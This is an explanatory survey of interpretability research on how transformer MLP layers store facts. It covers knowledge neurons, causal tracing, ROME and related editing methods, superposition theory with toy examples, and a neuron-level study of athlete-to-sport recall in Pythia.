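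The selection method practically guarantees a drop, so the 29% is weaker evidence than it looks. As the paper writes the formula, only one neuron changes at a time, so the integral of the derivative equals P(ā) − P(0), where ā is the neuron's normal activation. This is the probability the answer loses when the neuron is set to zero. The experiment therefore ablates neurons that were chosen because ablating each one hurts the right answer. The doubling result is better evidence, since the scores only cover activations up to the normal level.

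The researchers also collected new sentences from the web. The chosen neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on sentences that contained both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out, and 0.019 on sentences that contained only the subject, with a random word blanked out. The neurons may be responding to the fact itself, but for facts about capitals, a neuron that responded to any blank calling for a place name could produce the same gap.

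Dai and colleagues also tried to replace a fact's answer by editing the value vectors of the neurons thought to hold the fact. They subtracted the old answer's word vector and added eight times the new one's. The new answer came top in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. Because this edit is so large, the result is better evidence of which neurons are active on the prompt than of what their value vectors originally held.

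"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" tried to erase a kind of fact, such as people's places of birth, by setting to zero the values of the 20 neurons most often identified for facts of that kind. The damage was measured by perplexity, which rises as the model gives the right words less probability. Erasing places of birth raised perplexity by 107% on those facts and by only 1% on other kinds. Erasing places of work raised it by 141% on those facts and by 10% on other kinds. The damage was quite specific, but it affected a whole kind of fact rather than a single fact.

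The method has not worked well on GPT models. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, tested it on the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small with 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons each appeared among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, whatever the answer was. Zeroing a prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points. Balogh concludes that these neurons don't store facts but adjust predictions in general, mostly towards common function words. However, the test covers only the last layer of a small model, and Balogh leaves open whether the neurons in BERT are different.

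### Causal tracing

Ablation disables one part of a working model. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) instead corrupted the model's input and looked for the parts that could restore the answer. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times.

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record all of its internal states.
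2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the third run, they keep the noise but restore one internal state to its clean value. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state carried useful information about the answer.

They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. (For these separate figures the method restores a run of neighbouring layers at once, so it can't single out one layer.)

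In another experiment, the researchers held the MLP outputs at that token in their corrupted state, and restoring the residual stream in the lowest layers no longer helped. This suggested that the clean information had to pass through the middle MLP layers to have its effect.

Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers take in a subject and produce its properties, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. This claim is about layers, not individual neurons, and the experiment doesn't rule out other ways the model could recall the fact. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the general point that a successful intervention on one set of components doesn't show that those components are necessary or that intervening on others would fail.

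### ROME changes a fact without looking for its neuron

Meng and colleagues then tried to write new facts into a single MLP layer. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes only the down-projection W. For example, the aim might be to make the model output Paris as the Space Needle's location.

First, they run the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle" and record the activations of every neuron in the chosen layer at the last token. The average over these texts is a long vector a*. Next, they search by gradient descent for an output vector y* that would make the model say "Paris" if the layer produced it at that token, without changing what the model says the Space Needle is. They then need a new matrix Ŵ for which Ŵa* = y*, while the layer's outputs for everything else change as little as possible. The solution is

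Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹a*)ᵀ, where Λ = (y* − Wa*) / ((C⁻¹a*)ᵀa*)

Here C records which neurons tend to be active together on ordinary text. The researchers estimated it from Wikipedia. The added matrix is "rank-one", meaning it is one column vector times one row vector.

It's easy to check that this works. Multiplying the added matrix by a* gives Λ times (C⁻¹a*)ᵀa*, and the second factor cancels the denominator of Λ. What remains is y* − Wa*, exactly the gap between the old output and the new one. For any other activation vector a, the layer's output moves in the same direction, but only by the fraction

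(a*ᵀC⁻¹a) / (a*ᵀC⁻¹a*)

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the Space Needle activates both at strength 1, so a* = (1, 1). Another landmark activates only the first, so a = (1, 0). If the two neurons have equal entries in C, the other landmark gets half of the change, and the model may start to place it in Paris too. If the first neuron is active more often on ordinary text and has an entry of 9 in C against the second neuron's 1, the fraction falls to a tenth, because the formula puts most of the change on the neuron that is less often active.

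Meng and colleagues call a* a key and y* a value, which has caused some confusion because a key in the neuron-level reading is one neuron's reading weights. ROME's key is the list of activations of every neuron in the layer, and the edit generally changes every column of the down-projection by a multiple of Λ. The edit doesn't require any single neuron to represent "Space Needle." Meng and colleagues state that their hypothesis differs from the per-neuron view of Geva and colleagues.

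*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to several matrices in Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, so the method doesn't need neurons.

ROME did very well at editing facts. Meng and colleagues built a test called CounterFact, made of false statements for the model to adopt. They counted an edit as effective if the new answer became more likely than the old one.

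| GPT-2 XL on CounterFact | New answer beats old | Same, on paraphrases | Similar subjects still correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Editing the knowledge neurons worked barely better than making no edit. The test was not entirely fair to this method, because Dai and colleagues designed it for BERT. Still, the method that treats the layer as a whole succeeded on the same test.

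### Does tracing show where to edit?

If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best there. Meng and colleagues found that, on average, tracing effects were strongest and edits worked best in the middle layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether this also held for individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already predicted correctly. Then they edited each fact at nine layers and measured how much each edit raised the probability of the new answer.

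At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in this model, the correlation between tracing and editing success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The layer edited explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be stored in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits to other layers changed them easily.

A weakness of the ROME figures is that almost every edit succeeded, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Much of the variation that the choice of layer explains probably comes from the last layer's poor score.

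But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average. That left much of the variation unexplained, but adding the tracing results never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. The link was closest in a task that copied the set-up of causal tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject.

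One simple explanation is that every layer adds to the residual stream, so if one layer contributes three units of "Seattle", an edit to another layer can contribute six units of "Paris" and outweigh it. Hase and colleagues suggest something similar, that many layers could store a fact and some happen to. They still think tracing is useful for showing where information about the fact is present during a run, which is a different question from where to intervene.

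Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, extended the objection, though they studied attention heads and truthfulness rather than MLP layers and facts. An earlier method had identified 16 of a model's 1,024 heads as the location of truthfulness. Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for those heads, and it worked about as well as fine-tuning the attention outputs of the whole model. They then did the same for random sets of 16 heads, and those edits often worked just as well. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were each enough on their own. A successful edit therefore can't show that the edited place is special unless edits to other places fail.

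Several replies have defended localisation. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that some methods of finding facts are better than others. Methods that select parts of the model by their strong effect on the output tend to find those that turn a recalled fact into an answer. If an edit changes only those parts, a differently worded question can still bring out the old fact. Edits to the earlier parts that look up the fact were more robust. On this view, Hase and colleagues showed a problem with causal tracing but not with localisation in general.

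The link between tracing and editing also seems to depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models, LLaDA and Dream, that fill in many blanks at once instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between tracing and editing success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. Both correlations compare layers rather than individual facts, so even the 0.98 doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues.

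The layer to which a fact is traced can depend on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with the prompt "is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find ... in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording. This is only one fact, but it's hard to see how a fact could have a single location if rephrasing the question can move the result by eight layers.

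Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) give a possible reason in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. Using 2,000 prompts per model, they searched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for a minimal set of layers that the subject has to pass through for the model to answer correctly, while feeding the other layers information about a different subject. Almost every fact needed several layers. For about four facts in five, they also found a second, different set that worked, usually longer and deeper in the model.

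They propose that an edit works if it interferes with any necessary step, whether or not the edited layer stores the fact. The layers they tested include attention as well as MLPs, so the result isn't about MLP memory alone. They don't know whether the models ever use the backup routes in normal operation.

### Facts or patterns of words

Even a successful edit doesn't show what the edited weights contained. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, argue that it isn't knowledge. They ran the search for knowledge neurons in BERT on a grammar rule, that "this" and "that" go with singular nouns and "these" and "those" with plural ones, and it worked as well as it had for facts. The search found one neuron for all the pairs of plural determiner and noun, and another for most of the singular pairs.

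Switching off the plural neuron made plural words such as "these", "both" and "several" less likely. It did the same to "scattered", which occurs more often with plurals but is also correct with singular nouns, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to appear together, not the grammatical rule. Although the probabilities shifted clearly, switching off these neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the right and wrong forms. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite success rates between 1.7% and 47.9% for edits to knowledge neurons.

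The small number of reversals is weaker evidence than it seems, because the noun is in the prompt and other neurons can use it. The "scattered" example is stronger evidence, since it suggests that even a neuron with an obvious label may respond to a messier pattern than the label implies.

Niu and colleagues also tested ROME on more than paraphrases. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After an edit that made the model send people with a toothache to a lawyer, it still sent people with "tooth pain" to a dentist. They call what MLP layers store "token expression patterns".

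The failure on prompts that start with "Rome" counts against the word "knowledge" but fits a lookup quite well. ROME's edit takes effect when the layer's activations resemble those for "Canada". A prompt that starts with "Rome" never produces them, so the formula predicts no change. A dictionary from English to French doesn't work backwards either. Meng and colleagues had already said that their edits run in one direction only, and Rome could be the capital of both countries anyway. The toothache example is more of a problem for ROME, because two names for the same thing ought to lead to the same entry.

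Edits also often fail to carry over to facts that follow from the edited one. Niu and colleagues describe a test by Yao and colleagues in which an edit changes someone's university from Trinity College to Harvard, and the model must then give the city as Boston instead of Dublin. Edits passed such tests about half the time, compared with about 90% for simple paraphrases.

### Protecting the other facts

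Later editing methods keep the whole-vector key and try to limit the damage to other facts. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) describes it as a recurring finding that a long series of edits gradually degrades unrelated knowledge and general language ability.

The best-known remedy comes from *AlphaEdit* (2024). The method puts the activation vectors for many facts that should stay the same in a matrix K₀, then restricts the weight change Δ to directions in which ΔK₀ = 0. This makes (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, so the layer's outputs for those facts can't change. In the two-neuron example, protecting the landmark with activations (1, 0) means the edit may change only the second neuron's column. The Space Needle activates that neuron too, so the edit still works.

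This protection weakens the edit when the new fact's activations closely resemble the protected ones. If the Space Needle had activations of (1, 0.1), projecting a finished edit this way would leave only about 1% of its effect. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes the same trade-off in real models.

The guarantee is also weaker in practice than in theory. AlphaEdit estimates the safe directions from a sample of facts, and it treats directions that the sample hardly uses as if they were not used at all. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured the unintended changes AlphaEdit made in Llama 3 8B and found that they grew with each round of edits. These changes were often larger than those made by MEMIT, an earlier extension of ROME that spreads its edits over several layers and has no such guarantee.

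If every fact had its own neurons, most of these methods for separating facts would be unnecessary. The activation vectors of different facts would barely overlap, so editing one fact with ROME's formula would leave the others unchanged. The effort needed to separate them suggests that facts share neurons on a large scale.

### A neuron for Barack Obama

The best recent evidence for single neurons concerns people and places rather than facts. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) searched for neurons that respond strongly and steadily to one subject across many prompts. For 200 well-known subjects, 99% of the top candidates were in the first six of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers. The search also returned the same neuron for most misspellings and variants of Barack Obama's name, and the same neuron for Paris in several languages.

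The researchers then multiplied the Obama neuron's activation by −3. The model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind. The researchers also replaced a subject's name in a question with "X", gave X the internal state of an average subject, and switched on the subject's neuron. The right answer was among the model's top five guesses for 63.3% of the 109 questions it could answer with the name present. It was among them for 1.8% when the researchers switched on no neuron or another subject's neuron.

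Knowledge neurons never came close to this result, but it has caveats. Multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 reverses and triples its usual output instead of switching it off. This could erase Obama from the residual stream even if other neurons also represent him, so setting the activation to zero would better test whether the model needs the neuron. In the second experiment, the researchers chose the best strength for each subject from a range of up to 200 times normal, which they acknowledge makes the results look better. The effects were also weaker in the six other models they tried.

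The list also gives the same neuron for a few pairs of subjects: Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, Troy and Helen of Troy, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. For these subjects at least, the question may be closer to "does the name contain this word?" than to "is this the place?"

If the results hold up, these neurons fit the first half of the neuron-level reading well, since "is this Barack Obama?" is an easy question to name. But the neuron gives the model access to his wife, his birthplace and his party all at once rather than supplying a single fact, and Yona and colleagues think the facts themselves are spread over later parts of the model. After five years of switching neurons off and rewriting weights, there is fairly strong evidence that some layers map subjects to their properties, but nobody has shown that a typical fact has its own neuron.

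## Superposition, or storing more features than there are neurons

If every fact had its own neuron, a language model would soon run out. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million neurons, and Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) argue in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that it probably stores information about more people than that. The leading explanation for how models store so much is superposition, in which a model represents or computes more features than it has dimensions or neurons, with some interference between the features.

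The residual stream only has to store features that earlier layers have already computed, so that later layers can read them, but an MLP layer has to compute new ones, such as "this is Michael Jordan" from "Michael" and "Jordan", with only one nonlinearity per neuron. Storing features takes far fewer resources than computing them, and popular explanations tend to quote the capacity for storing.

### Almost perpendicular directions

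In a space of d dimensions, at most d directions can all be exactly perpendicular to each other. If they only have to be nearly perpendicular, the number that fit grows exponentially with d. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) give a short proof in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* Take random vectors whose entries are all 1/√d or −1/√d. The dot product of two of them is an average of d coin flips, each worth 1 or −1, so it's usually around 1/√d in size, and the chance that it exceeds μ in size is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). Since m vectors form about m²/2 pairs, the chance that any pair exceeds μ is less than 1 when m is below e^(dμ²/4), so a set of m vectors with no such pair must exist.

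This formula guarantees about 13 billion directions for GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions and angles between 85 and 95 degrees (a dot product of up to 0.087). Sanderson and Sun quote a viewer's estimate of well over 40 billion. They also correct the video version of their lesson, which seemed to show 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions, all within one degree of perpendicular to each other. A coding error had hidden the pairs outside that range. At one degree, the effect is hardly noticeable below 250,000 dimensions.

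When a layer reads a feature by taking a dot product, the small overlaps add a little of every other active feature to the result. If k features are active and their overlaps have random signs, the total interference is about √(k/d), which is 0.09 for 100 active features in GPT-3. But if all 100 overlapped by 0.087 in the same direction, the interference would be 8.7, much larger than a feature of strength 1. So superposition only works if features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at once.

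### Toy networks that learn to share

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds such arrangements. They generated artificial inputs x with 20 features, each of which was zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A tiny network had to squeeze the 20 numbers into five and then reconstruct them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction that stores feature i. The training loss was the squared error, weighted more heavily for some features than others.

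Without the ReLU, the network stored the five most important features and ignored the rest, however rare the features were. With the ReLU, it did the same when features were common. As features became rarer, it stored more than five, at first arranging the extra ones in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

The simplest case has two features in one dimension, with W = (1, −1). If only the first feature is present, h is 1, and the network outputs 1 for the first feature and ReLU(−1) = 0 for the second. If only the second is present, h is −1 and the outputs are 0 and 1. If both are present at full strength, they cancel and the network outputs 0 for both. Among inputs that contain at least one of the features, this failure affects about one in 200 when each feature independently appears in 1% of all inputs, and a third when each appears in half.

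Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two problems with superposition. An absent feature can look faintly present, which is easy to fix with a threshold. Two features can also be present at once, which is much harder to handle. As features become rarer, the first problem declines in proportion to how often they appear, and the second in proportion to the square of that frequency. Consistent with this, the toy networks tended to use perpendicular directions for features that often appear together and opposite directions for features that never do.

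Important features were the last to share dimensions with other features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), a later study of a similar toy model, found that frequent features were also better represented. It also found that changing weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, changed the amount of superposition.

These networks have no neurons in the middle, because they apply no nonlinear function to h. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU there and gave the network ten features and five neurons. When features were present at least half the time, each neuron held one feature. At 12% of the time, four of the neurons shared six features, and at 4% or less, every feature corresponded to a pair of neurons (five neurons form exactly ten pairs). These results come from the best of 1,000 networks trained at each setting, so a typical network may be less tidy.

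The middle ReLU wasn't useful in that experiment. Another experiment made it necessary by training the network to output the absolute value of every feature. The obvious method uses |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which takes two neurons per feature, so the network's 40 neurons could handle 20 features this way, but it was given 100. Every neuron served one feature when features were common. Some neurons became polysemantic as features became rarer, and all the neurons were polysemantic when each feature appeared in one input in 1,000.

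In between, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and several others with small weights. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations would involve its main feature, which could explain why many neurons in language models seem to respond to a single feature when judged by their top examples.

*Compressed Computation* (2025) criticises early toy models for requiring very little computation. It also points out that their hidden layer is narrower than their input, which makes it hard to tell real computation in superposition from the effects of compressing the input.

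### Six facts in four neurons

Suppose a layer has four neurons and needs to store six facts. Four neurons form six pairs, so each fact can have its own pair. When a fact's subject appears in the text, it adds 1 to the activation of each neuron in that fact's pair. Each fact's score is the mean activation of its two neurons.

| Fact | Neurons | Jordan only | Jordan and Ireland | Jordan and Hamlet | Jordan only, neuron 1 removed |
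| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jordan: basketball | 1, 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ireland: Dublin | 1, 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Gold: Au | 1, 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mozart: Salzburg | 2, 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Penguin: bird | 2, 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hamlet: Shakespeare | 3, 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

If the text mentions only Jordan, his fact scores 1. The four facts that share a neuron with it score 0.5, and Hamlet's scores 0. A later layer can subtract 0.5 from every score and apply a ReLU, which leaves 0.5 for Jordan's fact and 0 for the rest. Doubling the result brings Jordan's score back to 1. The same works for the other five subjects, so the layer makes no errors as long as the text mentions only one of the six.

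Jordan and Ireland together cause two false positives, because gold and Mozart also pass the threshold. Jordan and Hamlet have no neuron in common, so they switch on all four neurons and every fact scores 1. No readout could tell that this pair was present, because Ireland with penguins, or gold with Mozart, would produce the same four activations. If each subject independently appears in 1% of texts, about one in 40 texts that mention any subject will mention more than one, and this share rises to nearly half if each subject appears in 20% of texts.

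The key of neuron 1 is the sum of the directions for Jordan, Ireland and gold. Its question could be phrased as "Is this about Michael Jordan, Ireland or gold?", which is just a list of unrelated triggers, and in a large model the list could be very long. The neuron's value is half of "basketball" plus half of "Dublin" plus half of "Au", and nothing in the neuron determines which of the three is right. When Jordan appears, neuron 2 also writes half of "basketball", along with half of "Salzburg" and half of "bird". "Basketball" gets the largest total because it is the only answer that both neurons write.

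Removing neuron 1 loses three facts, because Jordan, Ireland and gold can no longer get above 0.5 on their own. On a text about Mozart, the output after the threshold doesn't change. On a text about both Jordan and Hamlet, the removal eliminates the correct answer "basketball", but also two of the four wrong answers, "Dublin" and "Au".

So reading the neurons one at a time fails for all four, although the layer as a whole still maps each subject to the right answer. The example is close to what the toy networks learned when they represented each feature with a pair of neurons.

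### How many functions n neurons can compute

Using pairs of neurons is only one way for features to share them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies the harder task of computing the AND of every pair among m yes-or-no features. The obvious method gives each pair its own neuron, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) like the Michael Jordan neuron. For 10,000 features, that takes about 50 million neurons.

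Their construction instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so the neuron activates whenever at least two features in its subset are present. To check whether "Michael" and "Jordan" are both present, one averages all the neurons whose subsets contain both. If there are 20 of these neurons, all 20 activate when both names are present. If the text contains "Michael" and "Everest" but not "Jordan", only those whose subsets also contain "Everest" activate. If there is one such neuron, the average is 0.05.

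Hänni and colleagues prove that the number of neurons needed for this grows only as a power of log m if the number of active features stays below a fixed limit and each input has its own dimension. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the number is about m^(2/3) according to the paper's abstract and about √m according to one of its theorems, both ignoring factors of log m.

Those factors are large. The proof for separate inputs uses a number of neurons proportional to (log m)⁸/ε², where ε is the allowed error. For 10,000 features, (log m)⁸ alone is about 52 million, so the proof doesn't guarantee any saving over one neuron per pair. A real network might need far fewer neurons than the proof uses, but the theorem doesn't establish whether it does.

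They also prove that in a wide enough layer with random weights, a suitable weighted sum of the neurons recovers any of these ANDs to within a small error. The individual keys in such a layer don't test for anything meaningful, and all the meaning comes from how the next step combines the neurons. This is an extreme case of a layer that can compute features its individual neurons don't detect.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, used a counting argument to limit how many ANDs a network can compute in superposition. They consider a network that can compute any chosen list of m′ ANDs if its parameters are set correctly. Different lists need different parameters, and specifying a list takes about m′ log m′ bits. A network with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers has roughly n² parameters. If each parameter holds a constant number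 of bits, m′ can't exceed a constant times n²/log n.

For 10,000 neurons, n²/log n is about 7.5 million (using base-2 logarithms), or 750 functions per neuron, though the unknown constant could change this a lot. Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to the limit. It computes m′ ANDs without error using about √m′ log m′ neurons, as long as only a fixed number of input features are active at once.

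Storing m′ features can take as few as about log m′ dimensions, so the number of stored features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. If an MLP layer's neurons have to compute something new, the number of functions they can compute grows only roughly with the number of parameters, though it can still be much larger than the number of neurons. Sanderson and Sun suggest that the exponential room for nearly perpendicular directions applies to these neurons as well as to the residual stream, which is too generous when the neurons are computing new functions.

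Both papers assume yes-or-no features, with only a few active at a time, and they show what is possible rather than what training produces. But Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their techniques in small networks trained in the ordinary way. This technique sends inputs through different, overlapping groups of neurons for different outputs.

### How many features the next layer can read

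A neuron reads the residual stream with a single dot product, and this restriction raises the number of dimensions needed to store features. When k of m features are active, classic results show that about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to store them, with no restriction on the algorithm that reads them. Garg and colleagues prove that reading with dot products takes close to k² log m dimensions, and that adding a bias and an activation function doesn't help much. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly quadruples the dimensions needed.

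According to the formula in the proof, about 22,000 dimensions are enough to read any of a million features to within 0.5 when ten are active, and 2.2 million are enough when 100 are active. This guarantee covers every possible combination of active features.

Random combinations of active features are much easier to handle. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many dimensions are needed to read the AND of every pair of features when the active features are chosen at random. The number grows with k rather than k². It also depends on whether one can adjust the reading units' threshold and on which of two definitions of success one uses. For very large m, the four resulting cases need 16, 8, 4 or 2 times k log m dimensions.

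The stricter standard of success requires the expected number of errors to approach zero, while the looser one requires only the chance of any error to approach zero. These differ because errors come in clusters. If the reading for "Michael" is far too high, many pairs that include "Michael" can go wrong together, so even a very rare bad reading can add a lot to the expected number of errors. At realistic sizes, the choice of standard matters less than the limiting figures suggest. For a million features with ten active, the paper's fuller formulas give roughly 1,400 to 2,600 dimensions, well within GPT-3's 12,288. These figures cover only the width of the stored vector. Each pair still has its own reading unit, so the result doesn't reduce the number of neurons.

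Garg and colleagues also show that a model can write a feature in one direction and read it in another that is almost perpendicular. Accurate reading depends on each reading direction being nearly perpendicular to the directions that write the other features. A neuron that detects "Michael" well may therefore have a key that looks little like the "Michael" direction. However, if all the vectors have lengths close to one, the reading and writing directions for a feature have to be similar.

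### Word pairs and dedicated neurons in trained models

Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained classifiers to detect a feature of the text from the activations of a few neurons, sometimes just one. For early layers, they chose 21 word pairs that mean something different from their parts, such as "social security" and "prime factors".

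Many single neurons could distinguish a word pair almost perfectly from other pairs that shared one of its words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One of these neurons in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe".

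Three neurons in one layer of a larger model all responded to "social security". Each had many other triggers, some of which activated it more strongly. But the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other observed phrase. The readout works as in the four-neuron example, except that each neuron has a much longer list of triggers. Word pairs are well suited to this scheme because only one pair can end at a given token, so the neurons never have to represent two pairs at once.

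The evidence is good but indirect. The researchers added up the three neurons themselves, which doesn't show that later layers combine them in the same way. Needing several neurons doesn't prove superposition either, because, as Gurnee and colleagues note, a model could represent "living female soccer player" with three neurons that each have one clear meaning. Neurons can also be polysemantic when there are no more features than neurons, if the features don't line up with individual neurons. The researchers argue that there must be more features than neurons, which is very plausible, but they didn't count the features. They did find that single neurons predicted word pairs better than random mixtures of neurons, so the neurons aren't arbitrary axes.

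The same study found neurons that seem dedicated to one feature, mostly in middle layers. One fires on French text, and another fires on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Setting the French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised the model's prediction error on French text by 8% and barely changed it on other text. In the largest model, removing one such neuron raised the error by only 0.2%.

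These neurons fit the toy models' prediction that common, important features get their own neurons. They're also the best support in the study for the neuron-level reading, although detecting French is very different from storing a fact about Michael Jordan. Their labels are still approximate. The French neuron also responds to French names in other languages, and many of the neurons for code ignore comments. Titles accounted for less than half of the activations of a neuron that seemed to be an excellent detector of paper titles, and most of the rest were section headings.

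### Connections that nobody needs

In the four-neuron example, mentioning Jordan adds half of "Dublin" to the layer's output. This link doesn't help the model and exists only because Jordan and Ireland share a neuron. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls such links interference weights. They complicate explaining a layer in terms of features rather than neurons. Sparse autoencoders try to recover the features, and Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained some with up to 34 million features. But even a perfect list of features would come with many accidental connections between them.

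Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, starting from different random weights. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a second toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring the small weights would not cleanly separate the two. They seem to overlap in real language models too.

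A more reliable test is to remove one connection at a time and see whether the model gets worse, but ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections to test. Olah and colleagues tried measures that need less computation on their toy networks, such as a connection's average effect on the output, and found some of them promising. They describe all this work as very preliminary. They also aren't sure that interference weights are safe to ignore, because these weights affect what the model computes and may help explain why small, deliberate changes to an input can fool it.

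## How one model maps athletes to their sports

Toy networks can learn to spread facts over shared neurons, but full-sized language models may store them differently. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how one model recalls which sports athletes play. They chose this kind of fact because a first name or surname alone rarely determines the sport. For example, the fact that Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan play basketball doesn't imply that a Michael Duncan does.

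The researchers found a group of layers that does the lookup, but they didn't find a correct account of how it works. They showed that two simple accounts are wrong, at least in their strong form.

### Reducing the model to five MLP layers

The Google DeepMind team used Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model that could do the task well for a large number of athletes. Each prompt contained one worked example (Tiger Woods plays golf), then an athlete's name and the words "plays the sport of". From a larger list, the researchers kept 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. They chose a high threshold to exclude answers that were right by chance, since picking one of the three sports at random would be right about a third of the time.

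The researchers then removed or simplified parts of the model while it still got most sports right. A few attention heads copy the sport from the last token of the athlete's name to the end of the prompt. The most important of these heads is in layer 16 (counting from zero). This copying is close to linear, so the researchers could replace everything from layer 16 onwards with three dot products calculated from the model's own weights.

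The prompt before the name mattered little. When the researchers gave the model only a name, they could still read the sport from the name's last token, so the model looks up the sport whether or not the text requires it. Attention after layer 1 also mattered little, but attention in layers 0 and 1 was essential because it brings the first name to the surname's position.

For two-token names, the researchers could replace even this early stage with the sum of a first-name vector, a surname vector and a constant. That left MLP layers 2 to 6, which together have about 50,000 neurons, to turn the first name and surname into a sport.

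| Version of the model | Right sport |
| --- | --- |
| Full model | 100% (by selection) |
| Three dot products in place of layer 16 onwards | 98% |
| Also name only, no attention after layer 1, MLP layers up to 15 | 94% |
| Same, but MLP layers only up to 6 | 85% |
| Same, without MLP layer 1 | 81% |
| Sum of two name vectors, then MLP layers 2 to 6 | 86% |

The last figure covers only two-token names, so it isn't comparable with the others. Random guessing would score about 33%, so the five layers clearly recall something, but they miss roughly one athlete in seven that the full model gets right. The researchers think the layers after 6 mostly strengthen an answer already there.

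These layers have more than 30 neurons for every athlete in the study, so storing the athletes' sports alone wouldn't require facts to share neurons. But the same layers also have to handle everything else the model has learned.

### Neurons that each recognise several full names

Google DeepMind's researchers first tested a version of the Michael Jordan neuron that allows for superposition. In this version, each neuron fires for several athletes and outputs all the facts the model stores about them. A neuron for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would fire if the first name is Michael or Tim and the surname is Jordan or Duncan, so it would also fire for Tim Jordan. Each athlete has many such neurons, each shared with a different set of other athletes. Adding their outputs together reinforces the right facts and largely cancels the errors.

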